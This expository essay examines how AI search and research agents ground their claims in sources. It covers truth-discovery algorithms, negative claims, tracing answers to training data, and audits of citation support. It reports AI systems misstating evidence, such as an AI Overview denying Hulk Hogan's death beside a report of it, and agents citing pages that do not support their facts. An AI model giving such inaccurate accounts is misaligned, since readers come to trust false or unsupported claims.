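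Selection misleads readers more when an answer shows several selected links. If the claim is false, about four of the 20 pages will still assert it. A reader who sees four links and takes them for all the evidence will calculate odds of 0.25 × 4⁴ = 64 to one for the claim, a probability of about 98%. Counting all 20 pages, four for the claim and 16 against, gives odds of about 67 million to one against it. An audit of the citations would find nothing wrong, because all four pages exist and support the claim. For the reader to correct the estimate, the agent would have to report how many pages it read and how many disagreed.

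### The ceiling on what support can achieve

Let *s* be the share of an agent's claims that its cited sources support. Let *a* be source accuracy, here the share of those supported claims that are true, and *b* the share of unsupported claims that are true. Then

*P*(true) = *s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b*

With good sources (*a* = 0.95) and unsupported claims that are true half the time (*b* = 0.5), an agent with 90% support gets 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905 of its claims right. Full support raises this to 0.95, which is the limit because the agent is then only as accurate as the statements it takes from its sources.

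With planted sources (*a* = 0.1), the same improvement in support lowers the share of true claims from 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 to 0.10. The agent follows the grounding requirement more strictly but is right less often, because its unsupported claims were true more often than its sources were.

More support helps only when *a* is greater than *b*. That is likely for recent or obscure facts, which a model has had little chance to learn. On familiar facts, a good model may be right more often than the average page it finds. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9, full support lowers accuracy from 0.81 to 0.80.

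The formula also treats *a* as fixed while *s* rises, but whether *a* stays fixed depends on how the agent reaches full support. If the agent deletes its unsupported claims, it reaches 0.95 in the first example, but the user loses the half of those claims that were true. If it searches until it finds a page for each one, it may have to settle for worse pages. If only 60% of the newly supported claims are true, the total is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915.

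### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

An agent may be able to estimate the accuracy of unfamiliar pages from how they agree and disagree on many questions. Truth-discovery algorithms start with a guess at each source's accuracy, use the guesses to judge which answers are probably true, and use those judgements to revise the guesses. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an example in which three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians and Source B is right about all six.

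| | Washington | Lincoln | Gandhi | Kennedy | Obama | Roosevelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | Virginia | Illinois | Delhi | Texas | Kenya | Georgia |
| Source B | Virginia | Kentucky | Porbandar | Massachusetts | Hawaii | New York |
| Source C | Maryland | Kentucky | Mumbai | Massachusetts | Kenya | New York |

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) presents a simple version of the loop. It assumes each question has one true answer and *n* possible false ones. A source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A* and any particular false one with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Each source therefore multiplies the weight of its answer by *nA*/(1 − *A*). If every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8 and *n* is 10, this factor is 40.

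For Lincoln, two sources give Kentucky, so its weight is 40 × 40 = 1,600. Illinois has a weight of 40, and the nine answers that no source gave have a weight of 1 each. Kentucky's probability is therefore 1,600/1,649, or 97%, and Illinois's is 2.4%. The probabilities are the same for the other questions on which two sources agree and one differs, while the three birthplaces given for Gandhi tie at 31%. The algorithm then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers, which is 0.39 for A and 0.70 for both B and C.

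In the next iteration, A's factor drops to about 6 and the others' to about 24, so A's vote counts for less. After several more iterations, the estimates settle near 0.25 for A and 0.71 for B and C.

The loop has found the worst source without an answer key, but it still gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace, with a probability of about 71%. In Li and colleagues' example, truth discovery chooses Hawaii, yet nothing in the table favours B over C. A agrees with B about Washington and with C about Obama, and the other four questions do not distinguish B from C. To choose Hawaii, the algorithm needs outside information, such as a few checked answers. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that equal starting weights can make the result depend on the majority.

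Google's researchers used a more elaborate version to estimate the accuracy of 119 million pages from 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web. Their model separates mistakes on a page from mistakes by the software that read it. They checked 100 high-scoring websites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, which rates pages by the links they receive, so selecting sites by popularity would have missed most of them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests the same idea in RAG, using a system that multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its source.

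### Catching copiers by their mistakes

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) added copy detection to the loop. They looked for shared errors, because independent sources often agree on the true answer but seldom on the same false one.

In a test on online bookstores, they assumed that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible false answers, and that copiers copy 80% of their data. Two independent sources then give the same false answer with probability 0.2²/100 = 0.0004. If one copies the other, the probability is about 0.16. Each shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, while each shared true answer multiplies them by 1.2.

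Their worked example has five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all of them. Two others copied from a third and share its errors, so a majority vote gets three researchers wrong. The algorithm at first also assigns a probability of 0.87 to a link between the accurate source and another that gives three of the same answers. Once it classifies those three answers as true, that probability falls to 0.18, while the probability for the real copiers stays high. Discounting the copiers' votes gets four researchers right, and adding accuracy weights gets all five.

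For the bookstores, Dong and colleagues checked author lists against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting was right for 71% of the books. Adding copy detection raised this to 83%, and adding accuracy weights and a measure of similarity between answers raised it to 89%.

Weighting sources by their estimated accuracy can make results worse when an algorithm ignores copying. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared flight times and gates on 38 websites. Simple voting, which picks the most common answer, was right 86.4% of the time. Most methods that used accuracy weights did worse, and one was right only 70.8% of the time. Groups of websites that shared bad data agreed so often that they looked accurate, and the websites that disagreed with them looked unreliable. When the researchers kept only one website from each copying group, simple voting rose to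 92.7%. An algorithm that detected copying automatically reached 94.3%. On stock data, the same algorithm did slightly worse than simple voting, because it counted figures that were almost right as shared errors and wrongly inferred copying from them.

### When sources share an error without copying

Even the best method on the flight data had no way to correct some errors. In seven of the 20 mistakes examined, more than half the websites gave the wrong answer, and at most three others gave the airline's own figure. As *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) points out, such algorithms estimate a hidden variable that explains the pattern of agreement, and the data can't be used to test the assumption that this variable is the truth. If most sources have picked up the same error, the algorithm will rate them as accurate and the sources that disagree as inaccurate.

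Copy detection helps only if shared errors are a sign of copying, which is less certain when language models write the pages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If independent web pages shared wrong answers this often, each shared error in the bookstore calculation would multiply the odds of copying by about 7 instead of 400. The figure of 7 is only a rough guide, because the study tested models, not web pages. Even if the pages hadn't copied each other, they wouldn't be good corroboration, because their errors would still have a common cause. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a related finding by Kohli that nine leading models, used as judges, gave about as much information as two independent votes.

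A source that copies only true statements leaves no shared errors to find. This usually does little harm, but someone can hide a planted claim among the copied truths. Dong and colleagues simulated falsifiers trying to change one answer among 25 honest sources. When the falsifiers copied everything from each other, even 1,000 of them failed. Four were enough when they took 80% of their other answers from a source that was right about everything except the target, and made up the rest at random. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers. The method therefore resists wholesale falsification much better than it resists a single lie among accurate statements.

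That attack works because most of these algorithms assign each source a single accuracy for all questions. This assumption can also cause errors when there is no attacker, since a website's accuracy may vary by subject. And if a source has answered only one or two questions, the algorithm has almost no data for estimating its accuracy.

Most of the algorithms also assume that each question has one true answer. In the flight data, a third of the inconsistencies arose because some websites reported when a plane took off or landed and others reported when it left or reached the gate, so both could be right. Other questions have no answer, such as the date of death of someone who is still alive. An algorithm that doesn't allow for questions without answers will choose whichever date its most trusted sources repeat.

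## Claims that have no original source

Requiring agents to ground claims in sources works best when somebody observed or decided something and a document recorded it, as with the opening of Bob Marley's museum. Many true statements in an agent's answer have no such document and need other kinds of support.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an honest citation could be |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | A clear sky is blue by day. | Nothing, or a standard reference work for a reader who asks |
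| Negative claim | No newspaper has reported this person's death. | A description of the search, or a complete list that lacks the name |
| Total or inference | London produces about a quarter of the UK's output. | Each figure with its source, and the arithmetic |
| The agent's own observation or computation | Three of the program's 212 tests failed. | A log that software kept while the tests ran |
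| Belief whose evidence is lost | A model answers from training that Yale's Beinecke Library opened in 1963. | A label that gives training as the origin, with a measured or stated confidence |

An agent that must put a link after every sentence can find a web page to cite for many claims that have no original source. But a page about software testing, for example, doesn't show that three tests failed.

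### Common knowledge

Wikipedia's editors disagree about whether obvious statements need citations. They have written guidance arguing that "you do need to cite that the sky is blue" and guidance arguing the opposite.

Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Citation Needed*, studied how Wikipedia editors decide whether a sentence needs a citation. They began with the explanations in more than 200,000 "citation needed" tags, but editors had often used that field for other things, such as reporting broken links. So they condensed the sourcing rules of the English, French and Italian editions into 28 rules, and asked 36 editors to judge whether sentences from featured articles, Wikipedia's best, needed citations after the existing ones had been removed. From this they drew up eight reasons to cite a source and five reasons not to.

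Editors ask for citations for direct quotations, statistics, surprising or controversial claims, claims about people's opinions or private lives, and scientific claims and historical facts that are not common knowledge. They don't ask for one when a statement is common knowledge, appears in the opening section and is sourced later in the article, is already covered by a nearby citation, or describes the plot of the book or film the article is about. Each list also has an "other" category. Apart from common knowledge, the named exceptions all cover statements that have a source the reader can easily find.

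When 35 English-language Wikipedia editors applied the categories, they marked 255 sentences as needing a citation and 80 as not needing one. For about 80% of the 255, the reason they chose was that the sentence contained a historical fact, a quotation or a scientific claim. Paid workers with no Wikipedia training mostly chose the same reasons as the editors. Many of the disagreements involved sentences that fitted two categories, such as a quotation about a historical event.

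Redi and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict which sentences in featured articles carry citations. It scored 0.904 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Individual editors scored 0.766, mainly because they asked for citations where the finished article had none. The scoring treats the finished article as correct, so it measures agreement with Wikipedia's customs rather than whether a reader needs evidence. When the network predicted why a sentence needs a citation, its average F1 over the eight reasons was only 0.28. It scored 0.04 for controversial claims, which are among those a reader would most want to check. It also failed on political debates, marking most sentences as needing no check.

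*Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to 18 languages, again taking labels from featured articles. In one example, a sentence putting London's output at £503 billion in 2019, about a quarter of the UK's, needs a citation because it gives statistics. A sentence about how scientists explore the moon in the film *Avatar* doesn't, because the film is obviously the source. Small open models trained for the task did much better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only instructions and sometimes a few examples. A developer who only tells an agent to cite whatever needs citing is relying on the weaker method.

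Small models trained only on English did well on English test sentences translated into other languages. On sentences from non-English Wikipedias, their accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower. Those sentences also cover different topics, so language alone may not explain the drop.

Redi and colleagues cite research by Forte and others, who found that editors add citations mainly to protect information they expect someone to remove. Whether a statement counts as common knowledge therefore depends on who is likely to challenge it. A cardiologist and a patient will challenge different sentences in the same answer, and an agent often doesn't know which of them is reading.

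### When silence is evidence

A single sentence on a page can support a positive claim, but a page that just doesn't mention a man's death doesn't justify saying "According to this page, he is alive". The evidence for a negative claim, such as that he hasn't died, usually comes from the search. Its strength depends on what the search would have found if the claim were false.

Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* illustrates it with Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because she would have heard. On Goldberg's account, her belief is reliable enough to count as knowledge if it is true and five conditions hold:

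- Some source exists that would report such an event.
- That source reliably uncovers and publishes news on the subject.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- Victoria has come across no report.
- She would have come across a report if there had been one.

In an interview with Iran Daily (2023), Goldberg gives simple cases where the conditions fail. Nobody can expect the *New York Times* to know about something that happened in Chicago 15 minutes ago. A person in a remote house in Michigan without internet or newspapers can't conclude anything from having heard nothing.

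Failures of the second condition are harder to notice. Goldberg points out in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022) that everyone would have heard if the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, but conditions in a local prison could be terrible without any newspaper reporting them. He also describes a well-informed friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen because, the friend said, he would have heard about it. The fall was large but had received little coverage.

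Sometimes the cause of a problem also keeps it out of the news. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* describes Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s, who hears from a colleague that the police regularly stop Black drivers for no legitimate reason. He doesn't believe it, because he assumes he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The claim is true, but the racial injustice that produces the stops also keeps them out of the news he reads. An agent that searched the same news coverage would also wrongly reject the claim.

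Bayes' rule shows how much the evidence from an empty search depends on the quality of coverage. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses the rule to examine the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Let *c* be the probability that a search would find a report if the event had happened, and assume that it finds none if the event hadn't. An empty search then multiplies the odds that nothing happened by 1/(1 − *c*). If the odds start even, an empty search raises the probability that nothing happened to 99% when *c* is 0.99, but only to 56% when *c* is 0.2. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) argues that, where coverage is good enough, lacking sufficient evidence for a claim is itself sufficient evidence against it.

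An agent therefore needs to estimate *c* before it makes a negative claim based on a search that found nothing. *c* is close to 1 for the death of a celebrity and much lower for the illness of a village official. It also depends on the agent's queries and on how much of each page reaches the model.

### Hulk Hogan and Yo-Yo Ma

An AI system can overlook reports of an event even when it has been well covered. The Star reports that Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a story in late 2025 that the wife of the wrestler Hulk Hogan might sue over his death. Punwasi hadn't known that Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview answered, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Beneath that answer was a *Daily Mail* article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

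Hogan was famous, and newspapers had already moved on to a possible lawsuit, so Goldberg's first three conditions held. If the model had the article in front of it, the fourth failed, because there was a report. If Google showed the article to Punwasi but didn't pass it to the model, the fifth failed. The word "credible" made the error worse by implying that the system had examined the reports and rejected them. Some caution about reports of a death is reasonable. Pedersen and Kallestrup give the example of *Der Spiegel*, which published an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012 while he was still alive. That risk is a reason to compare several reports, but it doesn't justify denying that any exist.

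Google's answer that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame is an even clearer error, because the linked site listed Ma among the 165 people inducted since 1998. The organisation that decides whom to induct is the original source, so a name missing from its complete list would be very strong evidence that the person had not been inducted.

The Star doesn't explain the error. One possible cause is that the model received only part of the page, since search tools often cut or filter pages before the model reads them. Supporting a negative claim about a list requires the whole list, even though one passage can be enough for a positive claim. Software could catch many such errors by searching the full text of every cited page for the supposedly missing name.

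An honest citation for a negative claim describes the search, for example: "Searches of two news archives on 3 March, under both spellings of the name, found no report of a death." A reader can use this description to judge *c* and repeat the search. Researchers often give a shorter version, as when Quaremba and colleagues write that, "to our knowledge", nobody had evaluated their task across languages before. Readers can learn from this phrase that the claim rests on what the researchers know of the field, but not where they looked.

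### Totals, inferences and the agent's own work

The sentence about London contains a figure and an inference from it. If one source gives London's output as £503 billion and another gives the UK's as about £2,200 billion, the agent can link to both and show the division, 503 ÷ 2,200 = 23%. Neither page needs to contain the phrase "a quarter". The reader can then check whether the two figures cover the same year and measure output the same way, which a single link at the end of the sentence would not reveal.

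Errors accumulate in long calculations. If an agent adds ten figures that are each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the time. A count also implies that nothing was missed. Saying that the Hall of Fame has 165 members implies that there is no 166th, so an agent that makes its own count from several pages should describe how it searched as well as how it added.

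When an agent runs a program or visits a website and finds it offline, the agent's own record is the original source. The record matters most when nobody can repeat the observation. For example, Google's system may write a new answer each time someone searches, even seconds apart, so a person who sees an odd AI Overview may have only a screenshot as evidence.

The citation for a computation should be a log of the code, inputs, output and time. Software has to write this log as the work happens, because a model's later account of what it did is newly generated text and may be wrong. The log shows that the agent did the calculation, but not that it chose the right one. A reader who can rerun the code can check the result without trusting anyone's account of it. Most of the research agents that Ding and colleagues examined don't make rerunning the code possible.

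### Beliefs whose evidence is lost

Most people know that Mount Everest is the highest mountain but can't recall where they learned it. Philosophers disagree about whether they need to remember. A foundations theory requires people to keep track of their reasons and give up any belief they no longer have an adequate reason for. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman objected that people generally can't remember their reasons and shouldn't try. He preferred a coherence theory, which *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) describes as one on which a belief's pedigree doesn't matter.

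Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, warns against this kind of argument, in which someone rejects one method of revising beliefs because it is too hard and concludes that the rival method must be rational. The argument is even weaker for machines, because a program can store the reasons for each belief and withdraw the belief when the reasons fail. Doyle calls this approach reason maintenance. An agent's notes could work this way, although the parameters of its language model don't.

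Harman also held that memory preserves justification, so a belief that was justified when a person formed it stays justified while they remember it, unless they have reason to doubt it. Frise (2016) raises three dilemmas against this view in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*. Even if the view is right, it covers only beliefs that were justified when they were formed. Sinan Dogramaci imagines someone who came to believe something horrible about your family purely because he disliked you, and who has since forgotten why he believes it. Forgetting the bad reason doesn't seem to make the belief acceptable.

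A model's answers from training raise the same difficulty. Some come from careful reference works and others from rumours repeated on many websites, and the model may state both with equal confidence. If the model then searches for a page that agrees with its answer, an honest description of the answer would be "from training, checked against this page".

### Tracing an answer to its training text

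People usually can't recover evidence they have forgotten, but a model's developer may still have its training text, so researchers have tried to find the passages behind an answer. *TRAK* (2023) describes this task, fact tracing, as identifying the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact. For an early benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues trained a model further on article abstracts, selected facts it got right only afterwards, and scored tracing methods on whether they found abstracts stating those facts. This scoring assumes that a model learns a fact from the passages that state it.

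In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole training corpus, which contains 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 365 million passages. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

The direct way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers, but training a large model even once is expensive. Their method, TrackStar, estimates influence from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how training on a piece of text would change each of the model's parameters. TrackStar compresses and corrects the gradients, scales each to length 1, and multiplies them:

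*influence = G(passage) · G(question and answer)*

The score is high when training on the passage would change the model in the same direction as training on the answer. Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words.

| | Keyword search (BM25) | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the first passage that states the fact (average of 1/rank, so 1 is best) | 0.687 | 0.338 |
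| Facts with such a passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average change in the answer's probability after one more training step on a retrieved passage | +0.83% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. Mistakes in the keyword search don't fully explain the difference. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

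Many influential passages reinforced only a name or a type of relation. For example, the model correctly completed a sentence saying that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. The model may have guessed the Ethiopian capital from an Ethiopian name. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage listed a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For facts that appeared moderately often in the corpus, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of a name. Some of the rest were unrelated, such as a podcast about comics for the city where Cadillac was founded.

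The two kinds of result became more alike as models grew and trained on more text, so they may differ less in today's much larger models. TrackStar also measures influence at the end of training, which may understate the influence of passages from which the model learned a common fact early on. But if the model did guess Addis Ababa from a first name, a perfect tracing tool would return a passage that no reader would accept as evidence.

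When a model answers by reasoning, there may be no source passage that contains the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two Cohere models, then looked for each answer in the 500 most influential documents. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion one. For simple mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for those problems often showed a method, such as code or a formula for the slope of a line. The same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type.

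Ruis and colleagues sampled 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the reasoning steps, and those answers ranked low in influence on the models' output. If they are right, an honest citation for a calculation would point to the working, because the model didn't take the result from any document.

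Exact matching avoids the computation that gradients require. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the open OLMo models that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. If an answer includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user can open a matching document and often find the original web page's address. Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the matches as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

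Word-for-word matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points below another method, because each new name broke the match. *DataDignity* (2026) addresses the opposite error, in which a document resembles the answer without supporting it. Its test gives models extra training on an invented encyclopedia, then mixes in decoy articles on the same topic that lack the crucial fact. On questions in disguised wording, its trained ranking model ranked the right document in its top ten 13.2 percentage points more often than the best existing method.

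*NanoKnow* (2026) still describes finding where a model learned a fact as an open research question. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that data attribution's distinctive use is explaining why certain examples matter, so that developers can choose better training data. That seems a more realistic aim than giving readers citations. A reader who wants evidence about Alemayehu Shumye needs a page about his death, and ordinary search is better at finding one.

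### Forbidding unsourced claims or labelling them

A developer can forbid claims without a source, or allow them with a label and a stated confidence. A ban gives readers a source to check for every claim, but it removes many true claims. In the Oumi audit that The Star describes, Google's AI Overviews were right 91% of the time in February 2026, but the links did not fully support 56% of the correct answers. If Google had withheld those, users would have received a correct and fully supported answer to 0.91 × 0.44 = 40% of the questions. In October 2025, when 85% of answers were correct and 37% of those were not fully supported, the figure would have been 54%. A ban would therefore have made the newer system look worse, although it was right more often. These figures exaggerate the loss somewhat, because a system under a ban would search harder for good links. Google objects that the benchmark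 contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for.

A ban also rewards an agent for citing any page that agrees with its claim. It can also remove negative claims that readers need, such as a statement that a search found no safety warning about a medicine.

Labelling keeps these claims, but readers can't check them against a source. They have to trust the stated confidence, which is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims marked 70% are true. A general label such as "from training" isn't enough. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time, and a single label would not separate the wrong claims from the rest. The label can also be wrong, because a model may not correctly report whether it used a page or its training. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether software can use the model's internal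 states to tell which it used. An agent also has less incentive to search if it isn't penalized for labelling a claim instead.

How confident an agent should be before including a claim depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a true claim gives the reader 1 unit of benefit and a false one does *k* units of harm. Including a claim with probability *p* then helps on average if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A claim that is 72% likely to be true is worth including if *k* is less than about 2.6. That probability may be high enough for someone exploring a new subject, but not for someone checking a drug dose, where *k* might be 100 and the threshold 99%. Readers can apply their own thresholds if claims have calibrated labels, but not if the claims are banned.

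A better rule would require backing that suits the claim, which could be a calculation, a log or a description of a search instead of a link. The choice between banning and labelling would then matter mainly for answers that a model draws from its training. Banning those answers makes sense for doses and legal citations, where errors are serious and documents usually exist. Elsewhere, labelling is the better choice, provided the developer has measured how well the stated confidence matches accuracy. Common knowledge should need neither a link nor a label, because warnings on obvious sentences would teach readers to ignore the warnings that matter.

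## Audits of whether citations support claims

Developers can ban unsupported claims or label them, but both require finding out which claims the cited pages support. To audit an answer, researchers split it into separate claims, open every page it cites, and judge whether each page supports the claim attached to it. People can do all of this, but a long report may contain dozens of citations, so most recent audits use a language model for some or all of the steps.

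*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well research agents revise their reports, describes a typical audit. One model extracts the claims, and software downloads the cited pages. A small model summarises each page to save money. Another model reads the summary and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. If the summary leaves out the sentence that supports a claim, that model will mark a good citation as bad.

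### Scoring a five-claim answer

Suppose an agent writes five sentences about a bridge, and an auditor opens the pages it cites. (The bridge and the pages are invented.)

| Claim | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A, B | Both give 1932. | Full |
| It has eight lanes. | A | The page gives eight lanes. | Full |
| It took eight years to build and cost £4 million. | B | The page gives eight years but no cost. | Partial |
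| It is the city's most photographed landmark. | C | The page describes the bridge but ranks nothing. | None |
| A storm closed it in 1974. | None | | None |

Researchers turn judgements like these into several different scores:

- Citation recall is the share of all claims that have full support. Here it is 2/5, or 40%.
- Some audits leave out claims without a citation, which gives 2/4, or 50%. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* reports this figure alongside recall.
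- Citation precision is the share of individual citations that support their claim. Three of the five do (A and B for the date, A for the lanes), so it is 60%.
- Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, give half credit for partial support. The cited claims then score 2.5/4 = 0.625. They combine this with the share of claims that have a citation, 4/5 = 0.8, by taking the harmonic mean: 2 × 0.8 × 0.625/(0.8 + 0.625) = 0.70, or 70%.

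The same answer therefore scores anywhere from 40% to 70%. Splitting the third sentence into a claim about time and a claim about cost would raise recall to 3/6, or 50%. An auditor who scores only whole answers would fail this one. Whole-answer figures look bad even when most claims are supported. If each claim in a ten-claim answer has an independent 10% chance of lacking support, 65% of answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

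None of these scores depends on when the bridge really opened. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has its judge give separate verdicts on whether the citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The judge may use extra sources to check the claim's truth, but not to make up for a citation that doesn't support it.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

Legal citations are a good way to test judges of citation support, because lawyers cite an exact page for an exact point. One real court filing quotes a sentence from *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* that does not appear in the opinion. A database lookup would confirm that the case exists but would not detect the false quotation.

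In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them, either by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number. He then gave the passage and the text of the cited page or document to thirteen models, one of them at two reasoning settings, and asked whether the citation supported the point.

| | Court opinions | Legal briefs |
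|---|---|---|
| Caught: an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Caught: another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Caught: the right case but the wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| False alarms on valid citations | 4–44% | 5–52% |

Models that missed a wrong page usually accepted it because it was on the same topic. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms but also caught the fewest wrong pages. When models were told to check that the cited page itself supported the claim, they caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Some misses may not be mistakes, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs.

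Errors like these can push an audit's result in either direction. Let *e* be the true share of bad citations, *r* the share of bad citations that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good ones that it wrongly flags. The audit will then report

*reported share = r · e + f · (1 − e)*

When checking for wrong pages in court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning flagged 60% of the wrong citations (*r* = 0.60) and 13% of the correct ones (*f* = 0.13). If 10% of citations have the wrong page, an audit with this judge reports 18%, and only about a third of the citations it flags are wrong. If 40% have the wrong page, the audit reports 32%. An auditor who knows *r* and *f* can solve for the true error rate, *e*, but estimating them requires a human-labelled sample of the same kind of answers.

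*GANDR* (2026) is a system that audits claims in legal answers. Judged against labels from two law-trained annotators, its checker caught 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80% of its flags were correct. The sample contained equal numbers of claims for each of the checker's verdicts, so the 80% would change on an ordinary mix of claims. Both annotators also worked on the project, which may have biased their labels. The checker still has known problems with negative claims.

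Two judges can also disagree about the same citations. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, researchers used GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge citations to papers that exist. GLM-5.1 rated 15.9% of the citations as not supporting the claim, while Opus 4.7 rated 10.6% that way. Both read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the body of a paper. The choice of judge affected the results less than whether partial support counted as support. GLM-5.1 rated 41% of DeepSeek-V4's citations as full support and 46% as partial, so DeepSeek-V4's support rate is 87% if partial support counts and 41% if it doesn't.

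### What support audits have found

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations in answers from four early AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

In the 2025 study SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues automated the process of checking whether sources support the claims in medical answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises the study as finding that between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models lacked full support from their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

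In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union published a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. That figure includes answers that named no source, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a support rate.

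Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited research agents built on 14 models, using 130 questions that call for a long search. Software paired each sentence with its links and tested whether the links worked. A model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were on topic, yet only 48% of its facts were supported, so a reader who only glanced at the linked pages would miss most of the errors.

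The true support rates are probably higher, because the audit can undercount support in two ways. When a passage has a single link at the end, the software applies it to every sentence in the passage, although the agent may have meant it only for the last. The audit also checks each cited page separately, so a sentence that combines information from two pages, such as the earlier example of London's share of UK output, can fail twice even though the pages together support it.

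The same problem affects their most surprising result. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of facts with support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think too much information caused the fall. That may be right, but an agent that reads more pages also has more chances to combine them, and this audit penalises that. Judging each sentence against all of its pages together would show how much of the fall is real.

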